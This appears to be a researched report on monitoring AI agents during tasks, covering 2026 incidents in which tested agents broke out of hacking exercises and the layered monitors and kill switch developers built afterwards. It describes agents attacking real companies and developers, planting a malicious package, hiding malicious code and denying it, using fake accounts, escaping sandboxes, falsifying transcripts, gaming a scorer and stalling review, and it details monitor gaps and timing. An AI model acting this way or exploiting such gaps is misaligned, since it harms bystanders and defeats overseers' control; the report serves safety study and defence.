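# Monitoring the Risky Actions of AI Agents, and Controls for Outside Testers

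## What is action monitoring, and why do outside testers need rules of their own?

Action monitoring means checking what an AI agent does during a task, so that a dangerous step can be stopped or at least discovered. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines AI agents as models that are connected to tools and act on their own over many steps. The tools might be a terminal, a browser or a code repository. A monitor is a second model, or a set of fixed rules, that reads the agent's reasoning, actions or network traffic and flags what looks dangerous.

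The obvious alternative is to have a person approve every step. Coding agents started out that way, but this check quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from the developer of the Claude models, reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also describes people paying less attention as the requests pile up.

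Before agents were in wide use, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) proposed that a second AI system review an agent's reasoning and actions. It listed the drawbacks as cost, loss of privacy, and the chance that text which hijacks the agent will also hijack the monitor. It also argued that actions people review only afterward should be easier to undo than actions that need approval first.

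### One task, from instruction to result

In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a programmer told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others sit on a shared server where colleagues use them. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

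The instruction reaches the model as text. The model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. Here it might reason that a branch nobody has touched for six months is dead. It then makes a tool call, which is a single request to act through a tool, in this case the text of a delete command. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before its next step. The full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results is called the transcript.

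A monitor can read at any of these points, and each provides different information. The reasoning may reveal whether the model recognized that the branches belonged to other people. The tool call shows what is about to happen, regardless of the reasoning. Network traffic shows where data goes and how much of it, which can expose problems nobody was looking for in the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed one of the 2026 incidents through "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In the branch example, though, traffic would be almost useless because a delete request to the company's own code server looks just like the programmer's daily work.

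Practice differs on how much a monitor should read. In Claude Code, Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the monitor so that a persuasive justification for a bad command cannot sway the verdict. Such a monitor will miss a plan that appears only in the agent's reasoning while the individual actions look innocent, so Anthropic treats it as a complement to reading the chain of thought.

Because a tool call is only a request, software can hold it until the monitor has given a verdict. Only a check at this point can save the branches, unless somebody kept a copy. A monitor that runs a minute behind is too late for that, but it can end the run before the agent moves on to something else. Both are live monitoring, which happens early enough to block an action or end the run. Offline monitoring reviews transcripts after the actions have taken place. It can find damage and lead to repairs, but sometimes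 late. For example, the intrusions that Anthropic discovered in July 2026 went back as far as April.

Live monitoring and logging are easy to confuse because both produce logs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a company's administrators can fetch event logs from one Anthropic product afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. It also explains that if hidden instructions in a document steer an agent into sending data out, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request, which leaves a later reviewer little to find.

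### How this differs from filtering a chatbot

Most readers know AI safeguards from chatbots that decline to answer. These refusals often come from a filter that checks the user's prompt and the model's reply for prohibited content, such as instructions for writing malware. A chatbot's reply causes harm only if a person acts on it. An agent's output can cause harm without that step, because its tool calls can delete data or make payments as soon as the software runs them.

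It is also much harder to judge an action from its text alone. A delete command is fine if the branch is the user's own and the user asked for the deletion, but harmful if the branch holds a colleague's unfinished work. So an action monitor has to know what the user asked for and, ideally, who owns what the agent is about to affect. It also has to follow actions across steps, because an agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next without either step looking alarming. Anthropic therefore instructs its monitor to judge what the script would do and to treat a chain of commands as one action. Filters on single prompts and replies have a similar weakness, because attackers can spread an operation over many requests that each appear harmless, as Abdullahi notes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

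A user may misuse an agent by directing it to do harm, or the agent may overstep by taking a harmful action that no one requested. These two problems call for different checks. Anthropic adds a third, outside attackers who plant instructions in files or web pages that the agent will read. The branch deletion was an overstep of the kind Anthropic calls overeager, in which the agent pursues a plausible way of getting the job done but goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent can also overstep by mistake, as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy. Describing its own models, Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not see them pursuing goals of their own in practice.

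To catch an agent that oversteps, a monitor checks whether the user authorised the action. That check is unreliable when the user is the source of the problem. In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking task that contained a hidden request to send out login credentials. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Its defences compared actions with the user's wishes, and as far as any software could tell, the user had asked for this. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could reach and where it could send data would have worked. Some rules therefore have to apply whatever the user says, and some protection has to come from outside the monitor.

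### What makes an action risky

Much of what a coding agent does needs no scrutiny. In the scheme Anthropic describes, the agent can, without a check, read and search files, because this changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, because the version history can undo the edits. The remaining actions are risky roughly because of how much they can affect, how hard they are to undo, whether the agent has the authority to take them, and how sensitive the data is.

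An action's reach, which engineers call its blast radius, is how much it could affect if it went wrong. Restructuring a live database can affect every customer, while running the same command on a test database affects almost no one. Anthropic's log includes an agent that tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic divides the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It argues that better training has steadily made failures less likely, while each new permission increases the damage they could do.

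Authority is harder to determine. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but not of that job, which might have been someone else's. Sensitivity matters even when an action destroys nothing. One agent copied an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Anyone could have deleted the copy, but that would not have made the token secret again, so an action may disclose information irreversibly even if the file change itself can be undone.

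The same considerations apply outside programming. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that handles errands across a user's accounts, asks for approval before it makes payments, deletes information or sends potentially sensitive messages, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). It may not trade securities or enter another person's account, even if the user approves. Actions such as switching off a log or loosening the agent's own permissions do not fit this scheme neatly, because they do no immediate damage but can hide or enable later actions. Anthropic's monitor blocks them by default.

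Developers and their critics share the aim of "universal" monitoring to some extent, but there is no agreed definition, and the meaning of "all" depends on what is being counted. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations, plus internal use of its coding agent Codex. That list does not include customers' agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes a system that routes each tool call through a classifier, whereas in the company's earlier engineering account, file reads and project edits skip it.

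The most usable meaning is probably that a monitor reviews every action of a stated risky kind. Such a claim can be checked if it also states whose agents it covers and whether the monitoring is live or offline. It allows harmless actions to go unreviewed, but it depends heavily on the list of risky kinds, which may be incomplete.

### Why outside testers are a special case

An outside tester is a company, non-profit or government institute that tests a model it did not develop. Developers use outside testers because they are independent and bring test environments that the developer would not have built. Outside testers also tend to work in conditions where the usual protections are weakest.

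The model being tested is often unreleased, and the test is meant to find out what it can do. If a filter blocks every attempt to write an attack program, the result measures the filter. Testers therefore get what this report calls reduced-safeguard access, meaning access to a model with some of the public version's protections switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled. The models described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) kept their built-in safety training, but the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse were removed for the sake of the measurement.

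The tasks are also unusual. In a common one, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine, by any method it can find, to retrieve a hidden piece of information. An agent that probes a server for weaknesses should set off an alarm in an office, but in this exercise probing is the assignment, and a monitor that flagged all hacking would flag the entire run. The monitor has to check whether the agent is attacking a permitted target, so it needs a written scope that lists the targets, actions and network boundaries the test allows. In AISI's case, the agents were deliberately given internet access, but nobody had explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its summary of the institute's technical report.

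These exercises also reward persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle never finds the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way through, which makes them more likely to leave the scope. Testers also run these exercises thousands of times. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. If all runs were alike (they weren't, so this is only a rough guide), a tester who did a pilot of 100 runs would almost certainly see no intrusions, while one who did a full campaign of 10,000 would have about a one in three chance of at least one.

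Finally, outside tests run on computers that the developer does not own. A tester normally runs the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. When a tester or a contractor operates the sandbox, the developer depends on that party's settings. In the July incidents, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular left internet access open while the model's prompt stated that there was none. Where the tester reaches the model through the developer's servers, the reasoning and tool calls pass through those servers, but the network traffic leaves from the tester's machines, so neither side sees the whole run unless they agree to share their records. Isolation can make this worse, because it may also block the security software that would otherwise monitor the agent.

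In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a separate set of practices. Customers who use the safeguarded public models are exempt. Some companies fall between these two groups because they have early access to less restricted models for defensive security work. Anthropic was still drafting companion rules for partners using one such model, Claude Mythos 5.

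## What happened when agents left their tests in 2026?

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. In each case the models were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by mistake, AISI's used one that AISI had opened on purpose, and OpenAI's broke through the barriers around them. Most of the evidence comes from the three organisations themselves, although METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined part of OpenAI's case and signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's.

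### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and this lack of access was supposed to contain them. The prompt did not list which systems were in scope, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

Anthropic judged in July that the most serious damage came from Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. In four runs, when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

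Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it looked for money to buy a phone number so it could get the address. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's defences removed it. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's database.

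An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person checking every few hours would have had a chance to step in. But Anthropic didn't find the April intrusion until July, or the January one until August. The first two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything either. Casar (2026), a US congressman who had written to Anthropic about the incidents, replied that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them, which he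 said Anthropic had not answered.

OpenAI had almost the same accident with the same partner. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. Since two developers' models did the same thing in one partner's environment, the set-up probably explains more than a quirk of either model.

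### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. To save time, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records, and covered the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and might not have found them without the outside investigation.

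It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet contact, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the search, and four is a small number to test it on. If each such incident had an independent one-in-three chance of being missed, a search would still find all four about a fifth of the time. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In the second stage, a Claude model reviewed the reasoning of other Claude models, which is a weakness if that reasoning is misleading.

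### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The prompt had given the models false information, and their reasoning repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It later dismissed that concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

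In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on what the models said they believed. Its main new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the recorded run, edited the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs of reality should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

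Researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the clues were clear enough to recognise. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

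The other two models that it studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A written scope might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic had been optimistic partly because the research model chose to stop. That model kept attacking in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

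Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to hide evidence. But the revision matters for monitoring, because anyone who takes a model's reasoning at face value can repeat Anthropic's July mistake. One of Anthropic's newer monitors made the same mistake when the company replayed the Mythos 5 incident.

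### The UK AI Security Institute: a connection opened on purpose

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models 122 times in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and AISI found no agent that tried to break through this barrier. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, but AISI had no monitor built to follow the exercise live.

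From July 25 to July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these counts to compare the models, because AISI has not established that they ran under matching conditions. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left account details and instructions on GitHub, a public site where developers share code, and later agents found and used them.

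Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent that worked for 34 hours. While searching the internet for anything related to the exercise, it found two software developers whose details happened to match words and entries in the simulated network. Neither had any connection to AISI. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a project that one of them maintained, and hid it alongside a genuine bug fix. It wrongly expected the code to eventually reach a machine inside the exercise. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code would have compromised anyone who worked on the project or later downloaded its installers.

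A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second fake account to vouch for its work. The maintainer still refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. The concealment makes this worse than Anthropic's four incidents, in which the models did not hide what they had done.

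On the morning of July 28, general monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team ended every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had started three days earlier. AISI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert, because it came only after the agent turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of its earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

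The test partly explains this behavior, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The reasoning that iTnews quotes is also hard to explain as simple confusion, since the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" and then treated the developers as part of the scenario.

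On October 23, AISI published a closer study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

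Anthropic replayed the same incident separately. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from a chosen point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay began well into a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% isn't the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone in a fresh exercise. The gap between the models is more informative, but it doesn't mean that the problem is confined to Mythos 5. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's previous models.

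In Anthropic's work on the PyPI incident, unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stop, whereas in AISI's study plain statements about a real person did not. The experiments used different transcripts and edits, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But they give testers little reason to rely on a warning in the prompt as their main protection.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: agents that broke through

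OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, without an outside tester. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all the sandboxes could fetch software from the same internal service. Agents used that service to leave each other messages, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

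This case was much larger than the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 server units of Hugging Face's live dataset service between July 11 and July 13. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model drove most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role.

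Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

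The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but the difference matters for a monitor that relies on transcripts.

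OpenAI had plenty of warning. By May 26, agents in training had reached the internet through the shared service, and an internal team had seen both the messages and some of the forbidden access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, but agents found a new way out the next day.

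Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. On July 19, another alert went off over agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until July 20. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the containment of the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

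The independent investigation can't show how well OpenAI handled those warnings. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit didn't cover the company's response to the incident. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact what they published. The chronology of missed alerts therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, which is easier to believe than a flattering one would be because it reflects badly on the company.

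### Which failures could live monitoring have stopped?

Later, on September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI says its monitor caught the agent. The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. Kumari groups the case involving Meta's Muse Spark model with those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

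Anthropic found its case by searching old transcripts, and general security tools raised the alerts at AISI and OpenAI. In the Anthropic, AISI and Hugging Face cases, the discovery did not come from a system that was reading the agents' reasoning and actions live.

| Case | How containment failed | Monitoring in place | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | No live monitoring | About seven months |
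| Anthropic, three incidents from April 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | No live monitoring | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI, July 2026 | Internet open by design; the sandbox held | General security monitoring, none built for the test | Three days from the first unsanctioned action |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared internal service | General security alerts; production safeguards absent | Eleven days from the July 8 escape to the July 19 alert; earlier alerts did not stop the agents |

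Better isolation was the first priority for preventing Anthropic's incidents. Someone had to check, before the first run, whether the machines could reach the internet. Live monitoring would have been a good second safeguard in runs that lasted ten hours or more, but it would have had to work quickly. The malicious package did its damage within an hour of publication, so only a monitor that held the upload until it had been reviewed could have prevented all of it.

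AISI could not cut off internet access, because it wanted to measure what an attacker with that access could do. It could have restricted where the agents could connect, and it is now building such controls. But GitHub is an ordinary place to fetch tools, and in network traffic an attack on a project there may look much like a developer submitting a change. A live monitor that read the agent's actions would probably have helped most in this case, and it would have had three days to do so.

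OpenAI needed stronger isolation between its agents and around the service they shared, because it could not count on a monitor to detect the use of an unknown flaw. Its existing tools did raise alerts on June 27 and July 5, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But faster detection would have changed little unless the monitor could end a run automatically or the people who received the alert had instructions to end it.

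## How do developers detect and stop a risky action?

OpenAI acknowledged in October that it had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the evaluation from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. It has since extended those monitors to evaluations of this kind, and in November it announced a central switch that can cut a research job off from the model. OpenAI uses these systems to detect what an agent has just done and try to stop it from doing more. For its own test environments, Anthropic added a classifier that checks tool calls before they run and blocks any that look like escape attempts.

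### How OpenAI follows up a suspicious tool call

Suppose an agent in an OpenAI evaluation can't open a file it needs. It finds a staff member's password in a settings folder and uses it in a tool call to log in to another server. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, that such activity can pass through before a person responds. None of them delays the login. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of three developers' systems, classifies OpenAI's review as asynchronous, which means it runs alongside the agent and raises alerts within minutes.

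Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call the numbers in between activations. They reflect what the model is processing, including some things that it never writes down. To build a probe, researchers record activations from runs in which a model misbehaved and from ordinary runs, then fit a set of weights that tells the two apart. The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

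score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. The probe raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, gives an example from outside OpenAI in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward, and built probes that detect this signal in real time.

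Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations in order to write its output. If a probe reads 10,000 activations, the sum takes about 10,000 multiplications per token. A separate reviewer that uses 100 billion parameters needs something like 100 billion multiplications for each token it reads. (These are round numbers to show the scale, not OpenAI's figures.)

OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*. In the example, the activations around the login might resemble those from earlier cases of password misuse, in which case the probe would pass the activity to the next layer. OpenAI is still working out whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. This sample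 is better at revealing repeated problems than at stopping a single incident. A harmful action that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being sampled, but if they miss the same kind of action in 20 separate runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the next layer.

Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. OpenAI therefore runs the more expensive check every time it reviews that work.

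Layer 1 is a reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, so in the example it can see that the password came from a settings folder and that nobody had offered it to the agent. A drawback is that the reviewer also reads any false statements in the prompt, such as the one in Anthropic's incidents that there was no internet connection.

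For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This is a sensible time for a review because the agent then works from the summary, without the full details. However, long turns can leave long gaps between reviews. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version and found that an agent could delay review indefinitely by never handing back control. OpenAI is now moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart.

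If the reviewer flags the login, an investigative agent takes over at Layer 2. It can use tools to read the whole history of the run across several context windows, look up the purpose of the evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The login was part of the task if the evaluation was meant to test whether the agent being tested could find and use a stray password, but it was a break-in if the task was to fix a bug.

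OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and for alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that leaves its sandbox or enters a system without permission. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. For example, an agent that misreports its results might be worth studying even if there is no need to stop its run immediately.

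On sensitive workloads, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. In the example, those records could show whether the other server accepted the login and how much data came back. Layer 3 is the first layer that systematically checks the transcript against other evidence, which seems wise because in July agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts.

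### Why the cheap checks come first

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% of computing during development. An investigative agent that read every transcript in full would presumably cost far more, since it may have to do about as much reading as the agent it is investigating.

An example with invented rates shows how the layers reduce the number of calls to review. If the probes flag 2% of a million tool calls, the reviewer gets those 20,000 plus the random 5% of the remainder, which is another 49,000, for a total of 69,000. If the reviewer and the investigator each dismiss 95% of what reaches them, about 170 cases are left. A team of people could read that many, but not the 20,000 that the probes flagged.

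The drawback is that a harmful action reaches a person only if every layer flags it. If each of the four layers recognised 90% of real problems and their errors were unrelated, only about 66% would reach a person (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The loss would be smaller if the layers tended to miss the same cases. Adding a layer to reduce false alarms can still lower the share of real problems that reach a person, so it makes sense to tune the first layer to flag too much.

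### From an alert to a stop

Whoever receives an alert has to notice it, understand it and have the authority to act. OpenAI grades its alerts by severity, and only the top grade, P0, pages the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to human responders work only during office hours, and that they are switched off for internal Codex traffic. If the password login happened on a Friday night, the alert might wait until Monday.

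Human reviewers can also misjudge what a monitor flags. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flawed training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The process worked much faster in the September case, in which an agent in training got onto the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to BusinessToday. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models. The Hugging Face case took roughly eight weeks. But even in 18 minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds would take 216 actions.

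OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping jobs such as training experiments and evaluations, on November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. Control Room records the job as terminated and returns a refusal each time the engine checks after that.

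This works because every tool call starts as text from the model, so an agent without model output cannot take a new step. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine rather than in its research code, which is spread out and changes often, so it is a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engine has fewer, more uniform code paths. The check would also remain in place if an agent damaged or rewrote the code of its own job.

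CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script the agent launched earlier could still finish an upload, for instance. Control Room stops the agent from making new decisions, but somebody may still have to shut down the machines it was using.

OpenAI says model output ends at most 35 seconds after the stop order. The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can keep using a cached permission just after the order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about seven more actions in 35 seconds. If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had all belonged to one job and acted at that pace, they could have taken about 4,900 more.

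OpenAI is trying to cut the 35-second delay to zero. For most incidents, faster detection would probably help more, because the delay starts only when the stop order arrives. In the September case, it would have added about 3% to the 18 minutes that had already passed. Letting the monitor give the order would save more time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor that accompanies frontier training can do this. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, and has not provided any independent test of the 35-second figure.

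Control Room is "fail-closed", which means that if it becomes unavailable, the engine refuses every request until the service is back. One fault can therefore halt research. But if the system were "fail-open", letting requests through when the check breaks down, anyone who crashed the service would switch off the protection, and in July OpenAI's agents had already taken control of one shared internal service. When OpenAI announced Control Room, the fail-closed rule applied to research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

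Before an OpenAI research job can use a model as an agent, it needs an approved safety case, which is an argument that the job's protections are adequate. Anthropic has begun building a comparable control to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its policy requires. OpenAI's customers run agents on different infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as more centralised and already equipped with ways to take a model offline.

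### Blocking the call before it runs

All of this happens after the login in the example. A check that runs before the tool call can prevent the login, and Anthropic built such a check for its own test environments after the July incidents. Its classifier looks for aggressive probing of the environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected access to the internet. When it flags one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the agent has already stopped, an hour's delay in reading the alert matters much less.

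Ending the task is important because it stops the agent from trying again. Suppose a classifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each escape attempt. If it only blocks the attempts it catches, an agent that tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. If the first block ends the task, that chance falls to 10%, because the agent gets through only if the classifier misses its first attempt. Agents in hacking exercises tend to keep trying, so the difference is likely to matter in practice.

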